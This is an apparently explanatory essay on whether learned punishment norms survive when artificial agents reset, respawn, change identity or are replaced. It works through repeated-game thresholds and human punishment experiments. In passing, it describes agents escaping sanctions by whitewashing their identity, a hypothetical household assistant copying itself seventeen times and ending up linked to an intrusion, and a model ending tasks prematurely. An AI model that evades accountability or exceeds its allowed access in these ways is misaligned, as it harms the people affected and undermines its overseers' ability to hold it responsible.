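# Whether learned punishment norms survive when agents can reset, respawn or be replaced

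## Punishment norms and the ways an agent can start afresh

In many groups each member can gain by exploiting the rest, and punishment helps hold the group together. A punishment norm is a shared pattern of which behaviour members punish, who punishes it and how; members both enforce the norm and obey it. Economists and biologists have long studied such norms among people, and computer scientists now study them among artificial agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions. After being punished, an artificial agent can return with no memory of the punishment or under a name that nobody knows, or a different agent can replace it. Human groups seldom face this complication.

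*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which agents share a field of berry patches. Eating berries earns reward. Replanting patches in a common colour makes the berries grow faster for everyone, but takes time away from eating. Suppose one agent only eats, so its neighbours hit it with a beam, and a second hit soon after the first removes it from the field for 25 time steps. It then returns with nothing to distinguish it, goes straight back to eating, and meets neighbours that treat it like any other agent. The punishment stopped it from eating berries and kept it away from its neighbours for 25 steps. Whether it achieved anything more depends on what the agent retains when it returns and what the others still know about it.

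### The dilemma and the sanction

The orchard is a social dilemma, meaning that each agent gains by defecting (here, by leaving the planting to others), though all do better if all cooperate. The smallest version is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time. The payoffs below come from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for cooperation among AI agents. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row.

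| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Because defecting is better by 1 whatever the other player does, game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. Two players who both reason this way end with 1 each when they could have had 2. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

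The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each player has 1 unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor α, which is larger than 1 but smaller than the number of players n, and then split equally among all players, including those who kept their unit. Each contributed unit therefore adds α to the group's total but returns only α/n, which is less than 1, to its giver. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, with three players and α = 1.5, each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if all defect. If only one defects, the defector ends with 2 and the two contributors with 1 each.

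A sanction, or punishment, is an act that reduces an agent's rewards in response to its behaviour. A guaranteed fine of more than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above, or more than 0.5 in the three-player public goods game, would remove the gain from defecting. Vinitsky and colleagues also count acts that delay the agent's later rewards or make them less likely. They require everyone to know which acts are sanctions, a condition that matters for norms. Their example is the car horn, which drivers dislike partly for its noise but mostly because they all understand it as a rebuke.

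In the model of Vinitsky and colleagues, a norm is a classification of behaviour as approved or disapproved, not a single punishment. Each member learns its own version of the classification from what the group has punished before. An agent must learn both when to punish and how to avoid punishment, and it can learn one without the other. The norm may not be good, since a group can punish harmless or useful acts as consistently as it punishes exploitation.

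Punishing also leaves the punisher worse off, if only because it loses time it could have spent eating. In the earlier three-player game, when A and B contribute and C defects, A and B have 1 each and C has 2. A then pays 0.3 to fine C 1 unit. If C expects the same treatment next time, it does better to contribute (1.5) than to defect (2 − 1 = 1), and from the next round everyone has 1.5. A and B both gain 0.5 a round from C's change, but only A has paid for it. B is a second-order free-rider because it benefits from others' punishment of defectors without paying to punish. B contributes every time, but if everyone behaves like B, nobody fines C. *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (2014) describes the system of sanctions as a public good in its own right, as open to exploitation as a forest or grazing land.

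A recovers its 0.3 only if C plays again in the same group and behaves differently. If C retains no trace of the fine, or a newcomer has replaced C, A gets nothing back. A fresh start for the offender therefore weakens the incentive to punish as well as the incentive to behave.

### What an agent keeps

A reinforcement learner is a program that learns by trial and error to earn more reward, a number its designers attach to outcomes such as eating a berry. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the standard description, in which the agent maintains an internal state z, a running summary of what it has seen and done. Its policy, a = π(z; θ), is the rule for choosing an action a given the state z. The weights θ, the adjustable numbers in the agent's neural network, determine the policy.

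The agent's past can affect both its internal state z and its weights θ. The internal state is its short-term memory and changes at every step. The weights change more slowly, as a learning algorithm shifts them towards actions that led to more reward. An agent that has just been fined may hold the event in z and act on it a moment later. Once z is empty, the fine can affect the agent's behaviour only if it has changed θ.

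Training usually runs in episodes, which are bounded runs of an environment. After each episode, the environment returns to its starting state, and Murphy notes that the agent typically reinitialises its internal state too. The agent keeps its weights from one episode to the next. This reset is a convention of training, and in some settings engineers cannot fully achieve it. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, explains that a complete reset of a phone takes several minutes and does not undo a social media post that the agent has already published.

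What the learner tries to maximise is its return, the sum of coming rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Game theorists use the same idea, and call the chance that an interaction continues for another round the continuation probability, δ. With γ = 0.95, the agent in effect looks about 20 steps ahead, and a fine 20 steps away has only 0.36 of the weight of a fine now.

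A language-model agent combines a large language model, which is a network trained on large amounts of text, with software that lets the model's output send messages or operate tools. Developers deploy most of these agents with fixed weights because continually updating the weights is costly and complex, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026). The agent then has only what training put into the weights and whatever fits into its context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that each call to the model begins from scratch, so an agent without a stored record carries nothing over from earlier episodes.

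The context may well be empty. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, as saying that when an agent's work spans several sessions, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Developers sometimes clear the context on purpose. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that engineers added context resets because an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit.

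A sanction can affect a deployed language-model agent only through text in its context, so a fine that doesn't appear there has no effect on the model's output. Even a visible fine may have little effect. The agent acts on its prompt, the instructions it receives, and *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) argues that a sanction may not change the agent's behaviour if it doesn't change the prompt.

Developers can give an agent an external memory. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a memory store made by their own company. An agent writes short rules to the store after each episode and searches them during later ones, while its weights stay fixed. Every agent connected to the store can read it, so a lesson from one agent's punishment could in principle reach an agent that has never been punished.

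### Deterrence, learning and incapacitation

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) observes that sanctions on AI agents can deter, reform or remove them, and can also satisfy people's wish for justice after a harm. These effects are easy to confuse because a single punishment often has all of them, but they make quite different demands on the offender.

Deterrence works before the act, when an agent foresees a penalty, weighs it against the gain and refrains. The agent need not have been punished before, but it must expect the penalty to reach it. If the punishment comes later, the agent must expect that others will still recognise it and that the interaction is likely enough to continue. The penalty must also fall on the agent that misbehaved. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) make this point about the law in *How to Count AIs*: if the consequences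 of one AI's misconduct fall on another AI, they do not deter the wrongdoer.

Learning happens after the act, when the agent is punished and the punishment changes what it does later. The punishment must therefore affect whatever produces the next decision, through a weight update in a reinforcement learner or a note in the context or an external store for a language-model agent.

Deterrence and learned habit can look the same from outside. A trained agent that leaves its neighbours' berries alone may be anticipating a fine, or it may be acting on a habit formed by fines in thousands of earlier episodes. Observers could tell which by seeing what the agent does when the neighbours stop punishing. An agent that weighs the risk of a fine should start to exploit its neighbours once it has evidence that no fine will come. An agent acting on habit would carry on as before until new rewards retrained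 it, which would never happen if its weights were fixed. A norm that rests on habit can therefore outlast its enforcement for a while, and observers can easily mistake it for a norm that is still enforced.

Incapacitation removes the offender for a time and requires neither foresight nor memory. If the group in the earlier example removes C, A and B share a pot of two contributions, and with the multiplier still at 1.5, each gets 1.5 a round instead of 1. Over ten rounds, each gains 5 units from C's absence. If C returns unchanged in the eleventh round, their payoffs fall back to 1. When the offender is software, removing one running copy protects nobody while another copy keeps playing.

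### Five kinds of fresh start

In a respawn, a removed agent returns to the same episode after a delay, as happens in the orchard. Because the episode has not ended, the agent normally keeps its short-term memory, and so do the neighbours who saw it removed. Designers can change this, for instance by wiping the agent's internal state when it returns or by clearing a visible mark that its punishment left.

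An episode reset erases the environment's state and the agents' short-term memory but leaves their weights unchanged. The offender, victim and punisher can't recall the earlier episode, though it may still affect how they all act.

Turnover is the replacement of some members of a group by agents with other policies or histories. An offender that leaves takes with it whatever it learned from punishment. If the punishers leave instead, the offender may be left among agents that do not know the norm. Turnover among software agents can be very fast. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes agents that create sub-agents for part of a task and often destroy them when the task is complete. It also notes that an agent can make lasting copies of itself without registration.

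In an identity reset, also called whitewashing, an agent abandons a name with a bad record and returns under a new one. It keeps its policy, memory and aims, but others can no longer connect it with its past. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes the temptation for an agent in a market to build up a good reputation, use it to attract business, cheat once for a large gain and start again. Leibo and colleagues compare this with the "phoenix company", a firm that its owners re-form to escape its liabilities. Starting afresh is harder for people, because they can't easily change their bodies and acquaintances.

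A memoryless instance is a running copy of a model that starts with no record of earlier interactions. Many can run at once, and if they share a name, outsiders see one agent with one history, which none of the instances can access.

Most agents have an operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and can restart or replace it. The operator appears in the last column of the table because a sanction can still affect the operator when no agent is left to punish.

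| Fresh start | Does the offender remember? | Do others recognise it? | Who bears the cost of the sanction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respawn | Usually, if its short-term memory runs on | Yes, unless its return clears the signs they go by | The offender, in lost time and any penalty |
| Episode reset | Not the event, though its weights may have changed | Not as an individual; their weights may still favour punishing that kind of behaviour | The offender during the episode; afterwards only through changes to its weights |
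| Turnover | Yes if it stays; a replacement has no such memory | Those who stay do; newcomers need someone to inform them | The offender if it is still there; otherwise perhaps a successor that inherits its place |
| Identity reset | Yes | No, unless something ties the new name to the old | The offender loses its old standing and pays for re-entry, which may cost little |
| Memoryless instance | No, unless its context contains a record | Yes, if it keeps a known name | Often an instance that did not commit the act, or the operator |

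An agent that has changed its name (a whitewasher) knows what it did, but nobody else does. Others may refuse to deal with a memoryless instance under an old name because of an act it has no record of. Better memory would help the instance but would not address whitewashing.

Actual systems can combine several of these. An operator can replace a misbehaving agent with an empty-context copy of the same model under a new name, so that the copy doesn't remember what happened and others don't recognize it. Even counting the agents can be difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up an internet connection, with help from other companies' agents. Three months later, investigators trace an intrusion to the house. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the assistant and its copies were one agent or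 eighteen. Arbel and colleagues distinguish tying each act to a responsible human from identifying AI agents that last long enough, with stable enough goals, for a penalty to influence them. Tying acts to humans makes it possible to punish an operator, who remembers and can rewrite a prompt or retrain a model, but it does not by itself give any agent a reason to behave.

Groups can also keep records or deposits outside the agent, where a fresh start can't erase them. A public record stores past conduct or sanctions for others to consult. A stake is a deposit that an agent or its operator forfeits if someone establishes misconduct, and others still hold the money if the agent disappears. Where neither is available, a group may impose dues, which are poor treatment that every newcomer must accept before the others treat it as a member in good standing. Dues discourage agents from starting again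 under a new name, but they also burden honest newcomers.

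## How long a future deters defection

Many groups have no way to fine a member, so they can punish it only by no longer cooperating with it. How much the offender loses depends on how many rounds remain and whether the others still treat it as a defector in those rounds.

### From payoffs to a threshold

Suppose two players repeat the earlier prisoner's dilemma (2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector while the other player gets 0), and after each round the game continues with probability δ. Both players use grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until someone defects and then defecting for ever.

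A player that defects now gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 2, a loss of 1. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after that with probability δ², and so on, so the expected loss is

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

A defector's loss, δ/(1 − δ), is also the expected number of rounds still to come. Deterrence requires this loss to be at least as large as the gain of 1, so δ must be at least 0.5. At δ = 0.8, the players expect four more rounds, and a defector gives up 4 to gain 1.

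*Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the general rule that, for any number of players, the one-time gain from defecting must not exceed δ/(1 − δ) times the loss per round. The required δ does not rise with group size, as long as everyone sees what everyone else does.

That calculation assumes players who work out the consequences in advance. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, asked when agents that learn by trial and error would keep to such a strategy. In their game, a player who cooperates loses c and its partner gains b. With b = 2 and c = 1, this is the same dilemma as above with 1 subtracted from every payoff. They found that grim trigger is stable among the learners if the discount factor γ exceeds c/b, which is again 0.5 for these values, but that it is fragile because learners sometimes try a random action and a single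 defection ends cooperation for good.

Shorter punishments avoid that, but they may be too weak. At δ = 0.8, one round of mutual defection reduces the offender's expected payoff by 0.8, which is less than the 1 it gained by defecting. Two rounds reduce it by 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, which is enough. With these payoffs, one round can never be enough, since δ is always below 1. Geng and colleagues find the same limit for learning agents. Their learners reliably learned a more forgiving strategy, win-stay lose-shift, which answers a lone defection with one round of mutual defection and then cooperates again. But this strategy is stable only if γ exceeds c/(b − c), and with b = 2 and c = 1, γ would have to be above 1.

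### When the offender may escape

Now let the offender escape punishment with probability ρ, because a reset cuts its link to the defection before the next round. If it escapes, its partner treats it as a cooperator and both go back to earning 2 a round. If it doesn't, it suffers the whole punishment. The expected loss shrinks by the factor 1 − ρ, and the condition for permanent punishment becomes

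(1 − ρ) · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1

At δ = 0.8 the condition becomes 4(1 − ρ) ≥ 1, so permanent punishment still deters defection as long as ρ is at most 0.75. For a two-round punishment the condition is 1.44(1 − ρ) ≥ 1, so it stops deterring defection once ρ exceeds about 0.31.

The limit stays the same even if an offender who escapes defects again. At δ = 0.8, a player that always cooperates has an expected total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. At ρ = 0.75, a player that defects whenever its partner trusts it also has an expected total of exactly 10. If ρ rises to 0.9, the habitual defector's expected total rises to about 12.1, and defecting is the better strategy.

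So far the offender has had one chance to escape punishment, but an agent that is restarted often by its operator may get a new chance before every round. The punishment then reaches the first round after the defection with probability 1 − ρ, the second with probability (1 − ρ)², and so on. This replaces δ with δ(1 − ρ) in the original condition, which becomes δ(1 − ρ) ≥ 0.5. The table shows the highest ρ at which each kind of punishment still deters.

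| δ | Permanent punishment, one chance to escape | Two-round punishment, one chance to escape | Permanent punishment, a chance before every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.33 | Fails even at ρ = 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

A longer future makes up for almost any chance of escape in the first column, but not in the other two, where the limit rises only toward 0.5 as δ approaches 1. Extra rounds at the end of the game add almost nothing to what the offender stands to lose if the punishment is brief or resets are bound to cut it short.

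A victim that forgets the defection has the same effect as an offender that resets. If the victim loses its record with probability ρ, it cooperates in the next round with probability ρ, so the offender's expected payoffs are the same. If each player independently starts afresh with probability 0.5, the punishment goes ahead only a quarter of the time, which is the minimum for permanent punishment to deter defection at δ = 0.8.

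Geng and colleagues studied a similar problem in a population where partners change. Each agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. Agents that cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones form a stable population if γq > c/b. With the payoffs used here and γ = 0.8, q must be above 0.625, so the reputation must be missing in less than 37.5% of meetings, the same limit as in the last column of the table.

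All of these figures depend on generous assumptions: the offender can reset without penalty, and the others immediately trust it as fully as before. If newcomers had to pay dues, the offender would lose something by resetting, and the group could tolerate a higher ρ. The figures also depend on both players knowing before the next round whether the defection still counts, and on the offender caring about what it earns after a reset. If an agent gives no weight to anything after its next reset, and resets occur with probability ρ each round whatever it does, its effective continuation probability falls to δ(1 − ρ), and the last column applies to it too.

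### What the folk theorem leaves open

Grim trigger is one of many arrangements that patient players can sustain. The folk theorem, which several game theorists developed in the 1970s and 1980s, describes the whole range. If players are patient enough and see all past actions, then, under some technical conditions, any average payoffs the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could secure against the worst the others can do. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The theorem uses a stricter version, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which this must also hold after a defection. This rules out threats that a player would rather not carry out. Grim trigger meets this condition because defecting is the best reply to a player who will defect for ever.

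In the dilemma above, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation at 2 each therefore qualifies, but so do much less attractive patterns. Two players could take turns exploiting each other and average 1.5 each. Or one could always cooperate while the other defects every third round, which gives them averages of about 1.33 and 2.33. If the exploited player ever refuses, both defect from then on. A patient player accepts the arrangement because 1.33 is better than 1, so punishment can sustain an unfair arrangement as firmly as a fair one.

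Universal defection also remains an equilibrium at every δ. If everyone else defects whatever happens, a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of 1 and changes nobody's behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues proved that, in the games in their benchmark, repetition with a high enough δ makes the cooperative outcome possible in equilibrium, but unconditional defection remains an equilibrium too. A long future therefore makes deterrence possible without making it likely. A group of agents that has learned to defect has no reason to stop just because δ has risen to 0.99.

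### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Deterrence needs a later round in which to punish. Suppose both players know they will play exactly four rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 4, so both defect. In round 3 they know that both will defect in round 4 whatever happens now, so the threat of defection in round 4 deters neither of them, and they defect in round 3 too. By the same reasoning, they defect in round 2 and in round 1. Game theorists call this backward unravelling. To avoid it, Tewolde and colleagues, like most experimenters, decide at random after each round whether to continue.

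A scheduled reset can act as a last round even if play continues afterwards. If every agent knows that all records will disappear after step 1,000, defecting at step 1,000 has no consequences, and cooperation can unravel backwards from there. Resets at unpredictable times do less damage because they only lower the effective discount factor δ.

The unravelling argument requires every player to reason this way and to be sure that the others do, and most real situations don't meet that requirement. If players suspect that some of their partners follow grim trigger regardless, they can do better by cooperating until near the end. Cooperation is also easier to sustain in groups whose members leave at different times, because the others still have rounds left to play when one member reaches its last.

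### Punishment among strangers

In the cases so far, the victim meets the offender again. In a large population, the victim may not meet the offender again, or may not recognise it. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that cooperation is possible even when each agent knows only what happened in its own encounters.

Pei (2023) explains the strategy in a set of lecture notes, *Lecture 16*. In each round, every player meets a random partner and doesn't learn who it is. Everyone starts by cooperating. Once either player in a match defects, both defect against every later partner. Those partners then do the same, and defection spreads like an infection until it reaches the original offender.

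The smallest example is a group of four. A defects against B in round 1, while C and D cooperate with each other. In round 2, A meets B again with probability 1/3, and both defect. Otherwise A and B each defect against one of the other two, who then start defecting too, so everyone defects from round 3. With the usual payoffs and δ = 0.8, cooperating throughout is worth 10 to A and defecting from round 1 is worth about 8.5, so the threat of punishment deters A. The threat is weaker than in a pair because A can exploit a second victim before being punished. The lowest δ that deters A is about 0.69, compared with 0.5 when two players always meet each other.

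Larger groups need even more patience, but not in proportion to their size. Wolitzky explains that the time defection takes to spread rises only with the logarithm of the population, because the number of defectors grows exponentially at first.

The victim's incentives are a harder problem. A player that has just met its first defector may believe that almost everyone else is still cooperating. Defecting would speed up the collapse of a group from which it still benefits, so a patient player may prefer to accept the loss and keep cooperating. Kandori avoids this problem by assuming that a player loses a great deal by cooperating with a defector, but Pei points out that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

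Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made players willing to spread the punishment by making it milder. At the end of each round everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, all players return to cooperation. Ellison set the chance of this amnesty so that a player who has seen no defection is exactly indifferent about defecting first. Once defection is spreading, causing one more player to defect does less additional harm, because that player would probably have met another defector soon anyway. Anyone who has seen a defection therefore prefers to defect. Ellison also showed that sufficiently patient players can manage without the random number, by treating one long game as several interleaved games so that defection in one does not spread to the others.

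Amnesties also let a group recover from occasional mistakes, but they don't help against players who always defect. After an amnesty, a player that has met many defectors may conclude that the population is full of them and see no point in cooperating again. Wolitzky reports from his work with Takuo Sugaya that if each player has some fixed chance of being a permanent defector, however small, then in a large enough anonymous population average payoffs fall almost to the level of mutual defection, no matter how patient the other players are. One more defector makes hardly any difference to the others in such a population, so an ordinary player has little to lose by always defecting too.

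Under this kind of enforcement, a new name doesn't help the offender, since nobody recognises anybody and the punishment falls on the whole group. Enforcement depends instead on the victim's memory. Suppose a newcomer replaces B after round 1, or B stays but loses its memory. Then only A knows about the defection, the other three are ready to cooperate, and A has gained 1 without being punished. At δ = 0.8, the threat still deters defection in the group of four if the chance of this happening is no more than about 0.61, compared with 0.75 in the pair, assuming no further replacements follow.

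Newcomers also weaken the punishment. They know nothing of past defections, so they cooperate with their first partner. If that partner is already defecting, the newcomer gets 0 and the defector gets 3. The threat depends on players earning only 1 a round after a defection, and a steady supply of newcomers raises their average above that.

Wolitzky describes an extreme case, in which newborn players replace those that die and any player can drop its partner and find another at once. Nobody can tell a newborn from a player that has just cheated and left. A player that defects and leaves every time gets 3 a round instead of 2, so cooperation in every round can't be an equilibrium, however long players expect to live. This corresponds to ρ = 1 in the earlier calculation.

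### How people respond to the continuation probability

Experimenters can set δ by using a die or a computer to determine at random, after each round, whether the game continues. The first such studies, around 1980, found only weak effects. In one by Roth and Murnighan, first-round cooperation rose from 19% at δ = 0.105 to 36% at δ = 0.895. But the participants faced a preset strategy, were not paid in proportion to their points, and played only one repeated game at each setting, so they had little chance to learn.

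Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, corrected these faults. He had 390 students play for money, with a new partner for each repeated game and pairs arranged so that players could not retaliate indirectly. In half the sessions, a four-sided die decided after each round whether the game continued, with probability δ set at 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, students played a known 1, 2 or 4 rounds, equal to the expected lengths under the die. From the fourth game onwards, after most of the learning was over, cooperation averaged about 9% at δ = 0, 27% at δ = 1/2 and 37% at δ = 3/4.

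The sessions with a known ending show that the number of rounds alone doesn't explain this. Students who knew they would play four rounds cooperated 35% of the time in the first round and 11% in the last, close to the rate in one-round games. Under the die with δ = 3/4, the rates in the first and fourth rounds were 46% and 35%. Theory predicts no cooperation in any round when the last one is known, so cooperation in the four-round games unravelled only partly.

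Dal Bó also compared two games with similar payoffs. Under the condition derived above, the minimum δ that deters defection is about 0.54 in the first game and 0.45 in the second. At δ = 1/2, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first game and 19% in the second. So the threshold matters, but even above it, pairs failed to cooperate in most rounds.

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested whether longer experience would close the gap. In the experiment, 266 students played between 23 and 77 repeated games each. The researchers varied δ and the reward for mutual cooperation and kept the other payoffs fixed. The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of each game, averaged over all games.

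| Points for mutual cooperation | Minimum δ for deterrence | Cooperation at δ = 1/2 | Cooperation at δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.72 | 10% | 26% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 19% | 61% |
| 48 | 0.08 | 39% | 85% |

Only the top left combination, with 32 points and δ = 1/2, falls below the threshold. Cooperation there dropped from 29% in the early games to about 6% in late ones. With 32 points and δ = 3/4, just above the threshold, deterrence is possible in theory, but only about a quarter of the students cooperated.

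One reason is that the threshold leaves out the risk that the other player won't cooperate and punish. In the game with payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, opening with cooperation loses a player 1 whatever the partner does, and gains δ/(1 − δ) in later rounds only if the partner follows grim trigger. If the chance of that is p, cooperating is worthwhile when p · δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1. A player must therefore be certain of its partner at δ = 0.5, while a one-in-four chance is enough at δ = 0.8. Economists call cooperation risk dominant when it is worthwhile at p = 1/2, which here requires δ to be at least 2/3.

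Risk dominance separates the experiments better than the threshold alone, though still imperfectly. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette 2016, final version 2018), a review, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. In the first round of the seventh repeated game, 56% of participants cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant and 16% where it was not. Payoffs mattered a great deal even with δ held constant. At δ = 0.875, cooperation ranged from 30% to 86%. The effect of δ also grew with experience. The review's estimates imply that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 13 percentage points to cooperation in people's first game and about 61 points by their fifteenth.

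None of these experiments included resets, but they suggest that the limits on ρ calculated above are optimistic. At those limits, a player who is sure its partner will cooperate does only slightly better by cooperating than by defecting, and people seldom cooperate when the advantage is that small.

People also punish less severely than grim trigger does. In the 2011 experiment, always defecting and tit for tat together accounted for about 80% of experienced students' choices. Tit for tat begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move, so an offender can restore cooperation by cooperating through one round of retaliation. The offender loses 2 in the next round, or 1.6 at δ = 0.8, compared with 4 under permanent punishment. If the offender has one chance to escape punishment, tit for tat therefore deters defection only when ρ is at most 0.375, half the limit for grim trigger.

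Language models have so far shown less sensitivity to δ than people. When Tewolde and colleagues had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the models' cooperation rates changed little. But all three values are above both 0.5 and 2/3, so a player that fully understood the incentives could also have behaved the same way in each. A test with δ below 0.5, where defection is the only equilibrium, would show whether the models respond to the length of the future or cooperate in any game that repeats.

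## What people do when partners change or the game restarts

The calculations above assume that players punish by refusing to cooperate, and only when they benefit from it. In lab experiments, people also spend money to fine defectors whom they don't expect to meet again. Economists call this altruistic punishment because the punisher gets no material return. Someone who punishes out of anger or a sense of fairness doesn't need to expect future dealings with the offender, so this kind of punishment might continue when group members are reset or replaced.

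### Paying to punish strangers

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it cost its giver 0.6 and produced 1.6 for the group. The students played ten rounds of this game and ten of a version in which, after contributing, they saw what each groupmate had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point removed 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30.

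If three members contribute everything and the fourth keeps its 20 tokens, the free-rider earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and the others earn 24 each. If all four had contributed, each would have earned 32. One punishment point from each contributor, at a cost of one token each, cuts the free-rider's earnings to 30.8, which makes contributing the better choice. But a player who cares only about money would not spend even that token in the last round. The students knew that there would be ten rounds, so backward induction implies no punishment and no contributions in any of them.

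Forty of the students stayed in the same group throughout (partners). The experimenters shuffled the other 72 into new groups before every round (strangers). The table shows average contributions out of 20.

| | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, final round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partners** | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |
| **Strangers** | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |

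Punishment tripled contributions among strangers, and contributions stayed high even in the final round. Fining someone in that round could not improve anyone's later earnings, but students evidently expected some groupmates to fine people anyway.

Stable groups still did better. In the final round with punishment, 82.5% of partners contributed all 20 tokens. Strangers never settled on a shared standard. Their contributions were scattered, and the most common amount, 15 tokens, made up only 14% of choices. Strangers fined low contributors too, so changing partners left people willing to punish but made it harder for them to agree on what members should contribute, which a punishment norm also requires.

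The software listed the other three contributions in a new random order each round, so the partners could not identify one another or punish a particular member for an earlier round. The group stayed the same, but each member in effect had a new identity every round. Contributions still came close to the maximum. The group didn't need to remember offenders because it could fine them as soon as it saw their contributions.

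The offenders, however, did remember being fined. In 89% of cases in which partners fined someone for contributing less than the full 20 tokens, that person contributed more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Among strangers the figure was 78%, with an average rise of 3.8 tokens. Strangers who imposed fines rarely benefited, because the person they fined had usually moved to another group.

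The strangers sometimes met again. With 24 people shuffled into groups of four, the chance of meeting a particular groupmate again in the next round was 3/23, or about 13%, although the students could not tell when this happened. Because repeat meetings could have affected the results, Fehr and Gächter ran extra sessions in which nobody met the same person twice. Neither contributions nor punishment differed significantly.

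The two economists made this the main design of a larger experiment, published in 2002. Groups of four again played for 20 units each, and each unit a player spent on punishment took three from the person punished. *Punish or perish?*, Sigmund's review of the field, shows that when groups played six rounds without punishment and then six with it, contributions fell in the first half and rose in the second. More than four in five participants punished someone at least once. Elster (2005) points out that they had no reputation to gain by punishing, because they never saw the same people again.

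### Anger, habit and expectation

In a longer version of the 2000 paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) report that free-riding made cooperators angry, and that their anger grew the further someone fell below the group's standard. They suggest that emotions make threats credible, because an angry person will carry out a punishment that a purely self-interested person would skip to save money. Later experiments support a causal role for anger. *Communicating emotions, but not expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* cites several experiments in which provoking anger led people to punish more, and one in which giving them other ways to vent it led them to punish less.

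Another possible explanation is that people punish one-off partners out of habit, because they are used to meeting the same partners again. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, tested this by hiding all fines until the end of the session. A hidden fine could not make anyone behave better before the session ended, so participants had no reason to pay for one to improve later rounds, either for themselves or for the offender's next partners. They punished anyway, which suggests that they valued punishing for its own sake.

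Contributions also held up in that experiment even though nobody could learn from being punished, apparently because participants expected free-riders to be fined. A member that forgets every fine it has received could in principle be deterred in the same way, provided it joins the group already expecting free-riders to be punished.

People who tend not to cooperate may still punish others. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, first identified which participants tended to match others' contributions and which tended to give nothing. They then had all participants play a one-round public goods game, with or without punishment. The free-riders contributed only if punishment was possible, but they punished about as much as the cooperators did. Among people, then, second-order free-riding (leaving others to do the punishing) is less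 common than self-interest would predict, even in a one-round game.

### When punishment pays for itself

Fines destroy money, and groups lose most of it early. In the 2000 experiment, partners with punishment earned less than partners without it for three rounds and more from the fourth round onwards. Strangers earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds. By the final round, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% for partners and 10% for strangers. Early fines convinced people that free-riding would be punished, so fewer fines were needed later.

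Gächter, Renner and Sefton (*The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*, 2008) placed participants in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds, with or without punishment. Each token spent on punishing someone took three tokens from that person. According to the magazine Reason, average earnings over 10 rounds were lower with punishment than without it. In the 50-round games, earnings with punishment started lower but rose quickly, while earnings without punishment fell throughout. Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* quotes Gächter's explanation that the threat alone kept people in line, so punishment was "very rarely needed".

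The threat of punishment weakened in the fiftieth round, which players knew was the last, and anger at free-riders did not stop people from taking advantage of that. According to National Geographic's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, earnings dropped in that round as some players risked free-riding and others punished now that nobody could respond.

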